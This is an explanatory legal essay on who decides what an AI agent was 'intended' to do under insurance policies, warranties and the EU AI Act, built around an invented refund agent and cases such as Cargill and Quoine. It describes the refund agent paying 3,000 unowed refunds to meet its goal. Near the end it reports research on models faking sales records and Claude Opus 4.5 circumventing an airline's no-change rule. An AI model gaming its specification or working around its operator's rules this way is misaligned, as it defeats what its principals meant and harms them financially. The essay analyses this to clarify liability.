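# Who Decides What an AI System Was Intended to Do When a Contract Depends on It

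## How a contract comes to depend on what an AI system was intended to do

Under many insurance policies and product warranties, whether a claim is paid depends on whether a product did what it was intended to do. Drafters wrote that language for alarms, machinery and other things with one obvious purpose. Businesses now have to apply it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out an instruction over many steps, such as answering messages, changing records or spending money, often without anyone approving each step.

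For years most insurance policies did not mention AI, and losses involving it fell under whatever ordinary cover a business had. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), which traces the first move away from it to January 2026. That month the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms behind most American general liability policies (the standard business policy for injury and property damage to others), offered insurers an optional clause excluding harm "arising out of" generative AI. By contrast, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) names Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL as sellers of cover for risks such as a model's underperformance. Whether a model has underperformed depends on what somebody meant it to do, so that kind of cover raises the question of intention.

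### The refund agent

Refunds make a convenient test case because software already handles them. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covered new customer-service tools from Amazon's cloud business. The Korean news site Digital Today reported that Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president, described an agent that ignored its company's refund policy and approved refunds by itself. The invented case below is harder because its agent breaks no written rule.

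A software vendor sells a retailer an AI agent that, according to the sales contract, "resolves customer complaints". The agent runs on a language model that the vendor licenses from another company, the model developer. In the agent's standing instructions, the retailer's operations manager tells it to reduce the number of open complaints and authorizes it to refund up to $200 per complaint. Complaints close fastest when customers get money. In one week, the agent closes complaints by paying 3,000 refunds, averaging $100, to people the retailer owed nothing. Every refund is within the $200 limit and the number of open complaints falls, but the retailer loses $300,000.

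### What policies and warranties promise

An insurance policy is a contract in which the policyholder pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay if a specified kind of loss occurs. Some policies cover the policyholder's own losses. Liability policies cover what the policyholder owes to others, and often the legal cost of contesting it. The trigger is the event a claimant must show before the insurer pays, such as a fire, a lawsuit, or a measured fall in a model's accuracy.

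In an insurance policy, the insuring clause grants cover, an exclusion removes some of it, and an exception to an exclusion restores part of what was removed. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance* (2018), a private body's summary of American case law, classifies these terms by their effect, regardless of the heading they appear under. Courts are free to depart from the Restatement. According to Feinman's *A User's Guide to the Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance* (2021), the Institute delayed approving it for a year, largely because of opposition from insurance industry interests.

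A warranty is a seller's promise about what a product is or will do. If the product falls short, the buyer can demand repair, replacement or money, depending on the terms. In the refund case, the words "resolves customer complaints" are the vendor's promise to the retailer. "Warranty" has a different meaning in insurance law, where it is a promise the policyholder makes in the policy. i-law's *Law of Liability Insurance* lists these promises under "Conditions", separately from the exclusions.

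### How courts read the words

American courts mostly read an insurance policy by the ordinary meaning of its words. According to the American Law Institute, a term has a plain meaning if a court can reasonably read it only one way when applying it to the facts of the claim and considering the whole policy. The same term can therefore be plain in one dispute and ambiguous in another. For example, hardly anyone would say that an AI agent had "resolved" complaints by deleting them unread, but it is less clear whether an agent resolved them if it paid 3,000 customers, who then stopped complaining.

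Judges can look for a term's ordinary meaning in dictionaries and earlier decisions, and some also consider how a trade uses it. In one of the Institute's illustrations, a fuel-delivery company's parked truck leaks overnight, and the insurer points to an exclusion for pollutants "being stored" on the vehicle. The company wins by showing that firms in its business routinely leave fuel in trucks between deliveries and do not regard that as storage. Trade usage might hurt the retailer in the refund case. Complaint-handling software often lets staff mark a ticket "resolved", meaning little more than closed, and the vendor would say that any retailer with a complaints department knows this. The argument works only against a party that could reasonably be expected to know the usage.

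Courts keep close to a policy's wording partly because insurers mass-produce policies. The Institute explains in its comments, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Contract Interpretation*, that a ruling on one standard term affects every policy that shares it, and that most buyers never negotiated the words or formed much of an intention about them. Under the Institute's older restatement of general contract law, by contrast, courts consider all the circumstances of drafting, negotiation and performance. So "resolves customer complaints" could mean one thing in the sales contract, where a court would read it alongside the vendor's emails and demonstrations, and something else once an insurer has copied it into a policy.

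Courts read an ambiguous policy term against the party that supplied it, normally the insurer, under a rule called *contra proferentem*. The rule does more than break ties between equally likely readings. Open Casebook gives the example of a judge who thinks it 70% likely that the parties meant the reading that favors the insurer and 30% likely that they meant the other. Under the Institute's version of the rule, the less likely reading still wins unless the insurer persuades the court that a reasonable person in the policyholder's position would not read the term that way. Courts also tend to read insuring clauses broadly and exclusions narrowly, which favors policyholders.

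English courts can resolve ambiguous policy wording against the policyholder. According to the law firm CMS's summary of *Reilly v National Insurance & Guarantee Corporation* (2008), the judge began with ordinary meaning and business sense, and gave ambiguous wording whichever interpretation produced the fairest and most reasonable result. The exclusion concerned fire equipment that failed "to perform its intended function", and the insurer won.

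### From a claim to a judgment

A claim usually goes first to an adjuster, who investigates it for the insurer and recommends whether to pay and how much. In the refund case, an adjuster would want the agent's instructions, its activity records, the sales contract and a sample of the complaints. If the insurer refuses to pay, the policyholder can sue for breach of contract, or either side can ask a court for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on what the policy covers.

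Liability policies involve two disputes at once, one over whether the vendor is liable and one over whether its insurer must cover the claim. Suppose the retailer sues the vendor, and the vendor's policy includes a duty to defend. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the insurer must defend the vendor if the policy would cover any allegation in the lawsuit if it were true, however weak the allegation looks. An insurer that doubts the claim is covered can send the vendor a reservation of rights, a written notice of the policy terms and facts on which it may later contest cover. It keeps paying for the defense in the meantime, and it can start a separate action asking a court to release it from that duty.

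In court, the judge decides what the words mean, and a jury, if there is one, decides disputed facts. In an example from the comments in Open Casebook, a service station leaked chemicals, and its insurance policy covers pollution only if the release was "sudden and accidental". The judge decides whether "sudden" means quick or just unexpected, and the jury decides whether particular leaks happened at discrete moments. A court would probably divide the refund case similarly, with the judge deciding whether "resolves" requires a correct outcome and the jury deciding how many of the refunds were undeserved.

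When the evidence is thin, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. The policyholder must first show that the loss falls within the insuring clause, and the insurer must then show that an exclusion applies. The law firm Kramer Levin calls this division well established. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, describes an appeal in which the policyholder had shown a sudden, accidental loss. The appeal court reversed the lower court's decision because the insurer then needed expert evidence of wear and tear or mechanical failure.

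An exception to an exclusion can move the burden of proof back to the policyholder. In the California Supreme Court's *Aydin Corp. v. First State Insurance* (1998), a company that made and repaired electrical transformers had contaminated the ground beneath its site. Its policy excluded pollution unless the release was sudden and accidental. The trial judge told the jury that the insurer had to prove the release was *not* sudden and accidental, the jury found that it had not done so, and Aydin won. The Court of Appeal reversed, and the Supreme Court agreed, holding that once the exclusion applied, Aydin had to prove the exception. It reasoned partly that a company knows far more about its own premises than its insurer does. That reasoning fits AI agents less well, because the retailer has the refund records but the vendor or the model developer may have the logs needed to explain them.

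### Three things "intended" can refer to

The word "intended" can refer to a specification, the written statement of what a system must do. The refund agent's specification is the manager's instructions to reduce open complaints and give no refund above $200. The agent followed those instructions, so by that standard it did what it was intended to do.

It can also refer to the purpose, which is the result the specification was meant to bring about, whether or not anybody wrote it down. The purpose here was to deal with customers' problems and pay those who were owed money, since no manager wants fewer open complaints regardless of how they are closed. By that measure, the agent failed 3,000 times.

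The remaining sense of "intended" concerns a person's state of mind, regardless of how well the product worked. Liability policies commonly cover only harm that the insured neither expected nor intended, as the policy in the Aydin case did. The American Law Institute takes such words in an exclusion to mean what the insured actually had in mind, unless the policy provides otherwise. Nobody at the retailer or the vendor wanted the refunds, so in this sense the loss was unintended even if the agent followed its specification exactly.

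These senses are easy to confuse, and the confusion can help one side. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, warns that an insurer may argue that an AI loss was not an "occurrence", roughly the accident that a general liability policy requires, because the business deployed the AI intentionally. The retailer meant to switch the agent on, but not to give away $300,000. American courts have disagreed about whether a deliberate act with an unwanted result counts as an accident, so the argument could succeed under some policies, but it is weak where the wording makes coverage depend on whether the insured intended the harm itself.

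Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people mean, sometimes give a system a measurable goal in an experiment and find that the measure improves while the thing they wanted does not. They call this specification gaming, and the refund agent is an example. Because the system met the written goal, the researchers have to say what they meant before they can call the result a failure. They can usually consult their own aims and rewrite the goal. A judge, however, has to determine the purpose after the money is gone, when each of the two parties gains by remembering it differently.

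### Who might pay for the refunds

The retailer bears the loss at first and may ask the customers for the money back. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* separates a chatbot's actual authority, which comes from the protocols and scripts the company has given it, from apparent authority, which arises when the company's conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on the bot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. A customer who complained honestly and received $100 could make a similar argument. The written instructions strengthen the customer's position because they allowed any refund up to $200. To answer that, the retailer must argue from the agent's purpose that the agent had authority to pay only refunds that were due.

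The retailer's next dispute is with the vendor, which will say that the agent closed complaints, as the retailer instructed, and that it promised nothing more by "resolves". The retailer will say that paying off a baseless complaint does not resolve it. Even if the retailer wins this argument, it may recover little, because an AI vendor's contract may disclaim liability or cap damages at a small amount, as Shumaker cautions.

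If the vendor does owe money, it will probably turn to its technology errors and omissions policy, which covers a technology company's liability when its product or service fails a customer. IRMI's glossary entry *technology errors and omissions insurance* lists losses from technology products and services among the main liabilities that such policies insure. The vendor argues to the retailer that the agent worked as intended, but if it loses, it needs its own insurer to accept that the agent did not.

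The retailer is less likely to recover from its own insurers. A general liability policy probably wouldn't cover the loss, whatever the agent was intended to do, because nobody suffered bodily injury or property damage. Most cyber policies, according to Rooprai and Saini, are written for a specific security event such as unauthorized access. Nobody broke into the system here, so the retailer would have to argue that the payments themselves were unauthorized, and that depends on whether the agent's authority came from the $200 limit alone or from the purpose behind it. A policy against model underperformance fits better, provided its wording counts refunds that weren't owed as poor performance.

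Even then the parties may disagree about how many losses there were. Where a liability policy applies its deductible (the part of a loss the policyholder bears) to each occurrence, the American Law Institute treats all harm from the same act or event as one occurrence. Suppose the retailer's policy follows that rule and has a $1,000 deductible. If the event was the manager's instruction, there was one loss and the insurer owes $299,000. If each refund was an event, there were 3,000 losses, each below the deductible, and the insurer owes nothing.

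The model developer is the party furthest removed from the money at stake. Its contract is with the vendor, and its promises are likely to be in its license terms and in whatever it has published about how the model should behave. If the developer promised only that the model would follow a business customer's instructions, the model did what was promised. If it promised that the model would detect when an instruction was defeating its own purpose, the vendor may have a claim to pass on to the developer, and the developer's errors and omissions insurer will have to decide what the model was intended to do.

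## Identify whose intention the wording makes decisive

The people involved in the refund case had different intentions. The vendor's staff wanted to sell an agent that closes complaints, the retailer's operations manager wanted fewer open complaints, and the model developer wanted a model that follows instructions. An adjuster can't say whether the agent did what was "intended" without knowing whose intention counts. Some clauses name the person, so the adjuster's first step is to check the clause for a name.

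Exclusion (k) in the standard general liability form of 1966 makes the policyholder's intention decisive. It removes cover for property damage that results when a product fails to perform the function or serve "the purpose intended by the named insured", who is the policyholder named in the policy. It does not mention customers' purposes. The exclusion applies only if the failure comes from a mistake or deficiency in a design, formula, plan, specification, advertisement or set of printed instructions that "any insured" prepared. It makes an exception for "active malfunctioning", where a product does positive harm.

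### The soy flour case

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided *Cargill, Inc. v. Liberty Mut. Ins. Co* (1979) on the phrase about the named insured. Cargill made Grits 3500, a blend of soybean flours for feeding microorganisms in drug production. It used flours that were surplus to its other products or unsuitable for them, so the mixture varied with what was on hand. But Cargill warranted a protein content of about 50% and the size of the granules.

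Starting in 1968, Abbott Laboratories bought the grits to make the antibiotic erythromycin, which certain microorganisms produce as they grow. Abbott kept its process secret, so Cargill did not know which microorganisms Abbott used, what else it fed them, or even which antibiotic it was making.

In November 1972, Cargill added trisodium phosphate to a different product, a milk substitute for calves, because buyers disliked how the product smelled. Cargill was already putting rejected material from the milk substitute into Grits 3500, so the phosphorus in the grits rose. The extra phosphorus altered the metabolism of Abbott's microorganisms, which then produced less erythromycin. Abbott raised the problem in early 1973 and at one stage claimed losses of as much as $500,000. Cargill settled for $100,000 in 1975. Its insurer, Liberty Mutual, had refused to cover the claim, so Cargill sued Liberty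 Mutual.

The judge asked the jury three questions. Did Abbott lose erythromycin because Grits 3500 had failed to do what Cargill meant it to do? Was that failure due to a mistake or deficiency in a design, formula or similar material? Did the loss result from active malfunctioning? The jury answered no to the first question, which was enough to defeat the exclusion, so it did not have to answer the others.

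Liberty Mutual asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the purpose of the grits was to maximize antibiotic yield. Its main evidence was an August 1972 letter in which Cargill recommended the grits to Abbott's purchasing department over ordinary soybean meal. Cargill praised their uniformity from shipment to shipment and their low content of "extraneous material", and mentioned a heat treatment that put more protein into solution "for better yields". The judge thought the letter was mostly, perhaps entirely, about protein and granule size. He did not separately discuss the words "for better yields", which seem to be the letter's strongest support for the insurer.

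The judge based his reading partly on the exclusion's wording. The exclusion refers to the named insured's purpose, so he considered the product from the point of view of Cargill, the named insured, which had good reason to know little about Abbott's use of it. Abbott's own fermentation engineer supported Cargill by testifying that Abbott had bought the grits primarily for protein, though granule size was also important. Liberty Mutual compared the letter to an express warranty, a seller's explicit promise. The judge called the comparison irrelevant because only Cargill's view of the purpose mattered. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit affirmed his decision for the same reasons in *Cargill Inc v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1980).

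Cargill paid its customer Abbott $100,000 over defective grits, in a settlement the jury found reasonable, and then recovered from its insurer because the product had not failed to serve its purpose. The two results are consistent because Abbott's claim was about what the grits did to its process, while the exclusion was about what Cargill had set out to sell.

The case also helps determine how many losses the refunds count as. Liberty Mutual wanted to apply its $50,000 deductible to every sale of grits. The judge applied it once, because he treated the change to the milk substitute's formula as the single occurrence that caused all the damage. By the same reasoning, the manager's instruction would be one occurrence, and the retailer in the earlier example would pay one $1,000 deductible instead of 3,000 separate deductibles.

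Exclusion (k) would not apply to the refunds because it concerns only property damage. If insurers used the same phrase in an exclusion for financial loss, the vendor would say under its own policy that it intended to sell an agent that closes complaints, and that the agent did so. Under the model developer's policy, only the developer's purpose would count. The two insurers could both read their policies correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same week of refunds.

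The vendor is in a weaker position than Cargill was. Abbott hid its process, but anyone who sells complaint software knows that retailers don't want to pay people they owe nothing. The model developer is more like Cargill. It supplies a general ingredient, often without knowing what its customers will make from it, and changing the model to please some of them can alter its behavior for the rest. Like Cargill, it could argue that one customer's use was never part of its purpose.

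### Products with no formula

Cargill also argued that Grits 3500 had no precise formula, so its formula could not be deficient. The Minnesota judge called this "sophistry" in a footnote. He wrote that having no design "is itself a design error" when a product fails to serve its intended purpose. The jury's answer had already settled the case, so the remark does not bind later courts, but it bears more directly on AI than any other part of the opinion.

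A language model has no formula, in the ordinary sense, for its behavior. Engineers choose the training data and write the training program, but nobody writes the billions of numbers that determine the model's answers or could identify which of them led the refund agent to pay off complainers. If Cargill's argument were sound, the maker of a trained system could answer almost any accusation of bad design by saying there was no design. The footnote suggests that this answer would fail. An insurer could say that the vendor erred by leaving the model to determine when a refund may be treated as due, instead of specifying this itself.

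Taken literally, the remark would mean that the design requirement barely limits the exclusion. The judge explained that the exclusion covers defects in design, not in production or installation. A batch of soy flour can turn out badly even when the recipe is good. But copies of a trained model are identical, so apart from mistakes such as installing the wrong version, nearly every failure to serve the policyholder's purpose would count as a design error. The insurer would then have to prove little more than the failure itself, and the case would depend almost entirely on whose purpose counts and how a court states it.

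Under the remark, the lack of a formula can be an error only if the product first fails its intended purpose. Cargill had no formula but won because the jury found no such failure. The exclusion also requires the mistake to be in something an insured prepared. In the refund case, the retailer's manager wrote the instruction to reduce open complaints. Unless the vendor's policy also insures the retailer, the vendor's insurer must find a mistake in the vendor's own work, such as the lack of a check on whether a customer was owed money.

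### A policy that names nobody

Some technology policies use similar words to grant cover. Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp.'s *Technology Errors and Omissions Coverage Form* (2014) covers damages that a technology company owes for a "wrongful incident" resulting directly from its products' failure to perform the function or "serve the purpose intended". The clause does not specify whose intention counts.

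Moving the words from an exclusion to an insuring clause also reverses what the policyholder wants to prove. Cargill wanted to prove that its product had served its purpose, whereas a vendor with the Philadelphia form wants to prove that the agent failed, and its insurer will argue that the agent worked.

The wording doesn't say whose intention counts, and the insurer would like it to be the vendor's. The vendor's staff built the agent to close complaints, and it closed them, so on this reading there was no failure to insure. It is natural to ask a product's maker what the product is for. But the 1966 form specifies the maker's intention in four extra words, which Philadelphia's drafters left out. The omission is only weak evidence against the insurer's reading, because the forms were drafted decades apart and Philadelphia's drafters may not have had the 1966 wording in mind.

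If the retailer's purpose counts, the agent probably failed, because the retailer wanted it to pay only people who were owed money. The form gives this reading some support, since it defines a technology product as one that the policyholder makes for others or supplies to others for payment, and it provides coverage only when the policyholder owes somebody damages. A vendor usually owes damages because a customer did not get what it needed.

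Customers have purposes they never mention. A retailer might have bought the agent hoping to halve its complaints staff, and it would be strange if the vendor's insurance covered the agent's failure to achieve that. The requirement that the vendor be legally liable should exclude most such cases. People within the retailer may also disagree about the agent's purpose. The finance director presumably wanted to limit spending, but the operations manager gave the agent a written instruction to reduce open complaints, and the insurer will present that instruction as the retailer's purpose.

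The wording could also refer to the purpose that the vendor and the retailer both understood when they made their contract. Sales law has a similar idea, fitness for a particular purpose, which depends on the seller having reason to know what the buyer needs. The vendor had reason to know, without being told, that a retailer wants complaints settled on their merits. On this reading, the agent probably failed, and the retailer's unspoken hope about staffing would not matter.

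A court could also set aside what these companies intended and ask what a reasonable buyer expects complaint software to do. The answer would probably be the same, although the insurer could rely more on the trade practice of calling a closed ticket "resolved".

The complaining customers and the model developer are weak candidates for the party whose intention decides the matter. A customer who received $100 for a baseless complaint got what they wanted. The developer's model followed instructions, but the vendor sold the retailer a complaint agent, and the developer's intention for one component is little evidence of the whole agent's purpose.

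The shared purpose seems the best reading, because it ties the insurance to the vendor's actual liability without making the insurer pay for private hopes. A court that finds the clause ambiguous may not have to decide which reading is best, because it will probably adopt any reasonable reading that favors the vendor. Both the retailer's purpose and the shared purpose meet that test.

The Eighth Circuit considered similar wording in *Eyeblaster, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2010) without saying whose purpose counted. A computer user had sued Eyeblaster, an online advertising company, alleging that its software froze his computer and made him lose the tax return he was working on. Eyeblaster's policy covered financial injury from a wrongful act that made its product fail to perform "its intended function" or serve "its intended purpose". The parties disputed whether deliberately installing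 cookies and similar tools could be a wrongful act. The court held that it could, and that the insurer had to defend the lawsuit because it had not shown that every claim fell clearly outside the policy.

As far as the opinion shows, the software did exactly what Eyeblaster and its advertisers wanted, and the only person unhappy with it was not a party to their contracts. This gives only weak support to a generous reading of wording that doesn't say whose purpose counts, because the insurer was disputing the wrongful act, and a duty to defend is much easier to establish than a duty to pay.

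A vendor that proves what its agent was intended to do may still be denied cover under the policy's exclusions. The Philadelphia form excludes claims arising from breach of an express warranty or representation, and from the failure of goods to conform to advertising. If the vendor proves the agent's purpose with the sales phrase "resolves customer complaints", the insurer will reply that the claim is excluded because it arises from a broken promise. The vendor can respond that the form also lists breach of warranties or representations about performance among its wrongful incidents, so the policy appears to grant this cover and then remove it. A court might well find that ambiguous. The vendor would still be safer relying on what the retailer told it before the sale, because a customer's account of its needs is not a promise by the vendor.

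The form also excludes payment processing software, which it groups with legal and accounting services. It excludes "over-redemption" too, which it defines to include discounts, coupons and other consideration beyond the budgeted amount. Neither exclusion obviously describes an agent that handles complaints, but an insurer facing a $300,000 claim would probably raise both.

### The provider's documents

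The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use "intended by the provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). That use is the one specified in the provider's instructions for use, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organization or person that uses the system for something other than personal activity. In the refund case, the vendor is the agent's provider and the retailer is its deployer. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

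The Act regulates AI systems, not how courts read insurance policies, but a drafter could copy its definition into a policy. The retailer would benefit because "resolves customer complaints" is in the sales material and would therefore become part of the agent's purpose, even if the vendor's engineers privately had something narrower in mind. The manager's instruction would not count, because the retailer wrote it. Cargill might have done worse under such a definition, because it makes a seller's statements part of the test. Cargill's letter to Abbott was only evidence of what Cargill intended, and the jury was free to give it little weight.

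A provider's documents can contradict each other. The vendor might promise on its website to resolve complaints but promise in its terms of service only to help close tickets. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address a similar conflict in explaining which systems are "high-risk", a category that brings extra legal duties. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Disclaiming them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The draft is not binding and concerns only classification, but a court that took the same approach to the refund agent would give the website more weight than the terms of service.

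Even with a definition this explicit, lawyers disagree about whose intention counts. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording, which mentions only the provider. The Commission's draft also holds providers to the uses they advertise, which DLA Piper accepts may complicate matters for providers. A deployer that changes a system's purpose and thereby makes it high-risk can take on a provider's duties, but that rule would hardly be necessary if users already set the purpose.

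The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, left the definition of intended purpose unchanged. A passage on safety components in its preamble refers to a purpose "determined by the provider". The regulation also shows how to treat two parties' purposes separately. Its ban on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent applies to a provider if making such images is the system's intended purpose, or if they are a foreseeable result and the safeguards are inadequate. It applies to a deployer only if the deployer uses the system for that purpose. An insurance policy could likewise have one term for what the vendor sold the agent to do and another for what the retailer used it to do.

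### The programmer's state of mind

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two computer programs make a contract that no human has seen. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After it changed some passwords, one of its programs could no longer get prices from other exchanges, and fewer orders were on offer. Quoine's system then classified two customers trading with borrowed money as at risk of being unable to repay, and bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

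That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoins per ether when the exchange supplied too little data. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins per ether. On April 19, 2017, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoins for ether that would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoins.

Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price, a defense that depended on what B2C2 knew or should have known. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the court could trace a trade back to the person who had written the rule behind it. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2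 in unexpected conditions. He had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, and Quoine lost on the contract claim.

The majority's reasoning is hard to apply to the refund agent. A language model may respond differently to the same complaint on different days, and nobody wrote a rule requiring this one to pay baseless claims. The trial judge in Singapore had expected the law to develop further for AI with "a mind of its own". It is also unclear who the programmer would be, since the developer trained the model, the vendor built the agent around it, and the retailer's manager set the agent's goal. The manager is probably the closest equivalent to Boonen.

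If so, when the manager learned of the refunds could matter. The Singapore court considered what the programmer, or the person running the program, knew at any point up to the contract's formation. A manager who noticed the refunds on Tuesday and left the agent running until Friday would find it hard to describe Thursday's payments as unintended.

Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. Boonen himself sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown" the morning after the trades. Mance's test suits trained systems better because it does not require anyone to have written the rule or foreseen the result. Any reasonable retailer would recognize 3,000 baseless refunds in a week as an error. The test would be less helpful if the agent had paid 30 baseless claims among 3,000 good ones, since some retailers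 would accept that in exchange for fast service.

### The wordings compared

The table applies these approaches to the refund agent, on the assumption that each clause extends to financial loss.

| Wording or test | Whose intention counts | Developer side (model developer and vendor) | Deployer (the retailer) | User (the complaining customer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion for failing the purpose "intended by the named insured", as in Cargill | The policyholder's | Each company escapes the exclusion if the agent did what that company intended | Its purpose counts only under its own policy | The customer's purpose is irrelevant |
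| Cover for failing to "serve the purpose intended", as in the Philadelphia form | Unstated; probably the purpose the vendor and retailer shared | The vendor probably has cover, subject to the exclusions; the developer's purpose matters little | It has a better chance of collecting from an insured vendor | The customer's purpose is probably irrelevant |
| "Intended purpose" as the AI Act defines it | The provider's, as its documents state it | The vendor must answer for "resolves customer complaints" | It can rely on the vendor's sales material, but its manager's instruction does not count | The customer's purpose matters only if the provider's documents describe it |
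| State of mind of the programmer, from the majority in Quoine | The person who wrote the relevant rule | Unclear, because nobody wrote a rule to pay baseless claims | The manager's instruction and later knowledge may count against it | The customer's purpose is irrelevant |
| Reaction of a reasonable trader, from the dissent in Quoine | No actual person's | The vendor cannot rely only on the literal instruction | It has a strong argument that the refunds were an error | A customer with a baseless complaint may have to repay the money |

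## Decide how broadly the purpose is stated

Once an adjuster knows whose intention counts, somebody still has to decide how broadly to state it. The retailer's operations manager could truthfully say that the refund agent was meant to reduce open complaints, to settle complaints properly, or to help the business make money. The agent reduced open complaints but did not settle them properly, and it probably lost the business money. Courts have had to decide how broadly to state the purpose of a toy, a basement floor and a fire-suppression system.

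### The Wild Rider

Louis Marx & Co. made the Wild Rider, a ride-on toy for children aged three to ten. After paying part of a settlement over the toy, Marx claimed the money from its insurer, Continental. Continental relied on exclusion (k), the clause from the Cargill case, which removes cover when a design mistake makes a product fail to serve the purpose its maker intended.

In *Continental Insurance Co. v. Louis Marx & Co.*, both sides agreed that the toy, called the Wild Rider, had worked as designed and had no mechanical defect. To win, Continental had to describe the toy's purpose in a way that meant it had failed even though it worked properly. Continental argued that Marx had meant the toy to give a safe, controlled ride, while Marx said it had meant the toy to amuse children. Marx won at trial, lost in an intermediate appeals court, and won again in the Ohio Supreme Court in 1980.

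Because an insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, Continental had to prove that safety was the purpose. Its only evidence was an advertising circular that used the word "safe" once, but also called the Wild Rider a "thrill toy" and promised thrills "tame enough for the timid, wild enough for the adventurous". The judges held that this was not enough, and that the circular as a whole suggested that the toy's purpose was amusement. They accepted that Marx probably wanted the toy to be safe, but they treated safety as a desirable characteristic and amusement as the primary purpose, and nobody had shown that the Wild Rider failed to amuse.

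In a footnote, the judges gave a reason that does not depend on the circular. If safety were the purpose, insurers could refuse most claims for harm from badly designed products, because the injury would usually prove that the product was unsafe. Manufacturers buy liability insurance largely for claims like these, so the exclusion would remove much of the cover they had paid for.

An AI policy would have the same problem if it described an agent's purpose as "acting in the customer's interests", because almost any loss would then show that the agent had failed at its purpose. The vendor would have very little cover if that wording appeared in an exclusion. In an insuring clause, the insurer would have to pay for nearly every loss the vendor was liable for, which is probably more than it had priced for.

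### The cheaper floor

In 1965, the city of Cranston, Rhode Island, wanted a new police headquarters, but every bid exceeded its budget. It asked a construction firm, Bowerman Brothers, to look for savings in the architect's plans. Bowerman's estimator suggested a thinner concrete slab for the basement floor, with mesh instead of steel rods. The city approved the changes, and another company built the headquarters. In February 1968, the city noticed the basement floor was settling. It later sued Bowerman and the architect for $250,000.

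Bowerman's liability policy also contained exclusion (k). In the First Circuit appeal *American Employers' Insurance Company v. Maryland Casualty Company* (1975), Bowerman argued that its work was intended solely to cut costs. Because the work had done so, Bowerman argued, it had served its purpose and the exclusion did not apply.

The judges rejected this argument. They wrote that if the city had wanted only lower costs, it could have done the job itself, but it hired Bowerman for its professional skill in saving money while keeping the building sound, "as Bowerman well knew". In a footnote, they added that a floor design's purpose "inherently includes avoidance of settling". They also held that the floor had not actively malfunctioned, so the exclusion applied and the insurer owed nothing.

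As far as the opinion shows, nobody had written down the condition that the building stay sound. The judges inferred it from what the city needed and what Bowerman knew, even though only the policyholder's purpose counts under exclusion (k). They also had some evidence of what Bowerman itself wanted, since it had recommended the cheaper floor after "much discussion" and had been trying to avoid this kind of damage. Cargill, by contrast, knew little about what its customer did with the soy flour.

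A floor's purpose includes staying level, but a toy's purpose does not include being safe for children. Thinner evidence in the Wild Rider case explains part of the difference. Another reason is that staying level is specific to floors, whereas people want every product to be safe, so including safety in the purpose would bring most claims within the exclusion. The distinction is imperfect because a badly designed floor will usually damage the building, which left Bowerman with little cover for its design mistakes. The First Circuit accepted that result, observing that Bowerman had not shown that it thought it was buying malpractice insurance, which costs more and covers bad advice.

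Cutting costs is also an incomplete purpose in a way that amusing children is not. If the easiest way to achieve a stated goal is something no buyer would accept, whoever stated the goal probably left out part of the purpose. Omitting a basement floor would cut its cost the most, and deleting open complaints would be the quickest way to reduce them. By this test, the refund agent's instruction is more like Bowerman's assignment than the toy.

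### The same argument in AI research

Bowerman's argument would excuse most specification gaming, because a system that games its specification does meet the written goal. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures how often models do this in eight settings. In one, a model records confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but the valid sales fall short of its quota. It games the specification if it reaches the quota anyway, for example by logging another person's sale as its own. Every leading model in the study gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

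A case from 2025 is closer to the refund agent and harder to classify. The AI company Anthropic describes it in a system card, a technical report on the abilities and safety of its model Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic tested the model on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. In the airline conversations, the airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy bookings, and the correct response in the test is to refuse them.

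Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule when customers were in difficulty, such as needing to reschedule after a death in the family. It sometimes canceled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted. It also upgraded customers to a cabin class that permits changes and then changed their flights.

This case matches Bowerman's for most of its length:

1. The person giving the instruction leaves something out. The city asked for savings, and the airline prohibited "modification".
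2. The work satisfies the literal words. The redesigned floor cost less, and the model never directly modified a basic economy ticket.
3. The result conflicts with an unwritten aim. The city wanted a sound building, and the airline apparently wanted to hold buyers of its cheapest tickets to the flights they had booked.
4. Somebody has to show that the unwritten aim was part of the purpose. The First Circuit could rely on what any builder knows about floors, but the airline's aim is less obvious.

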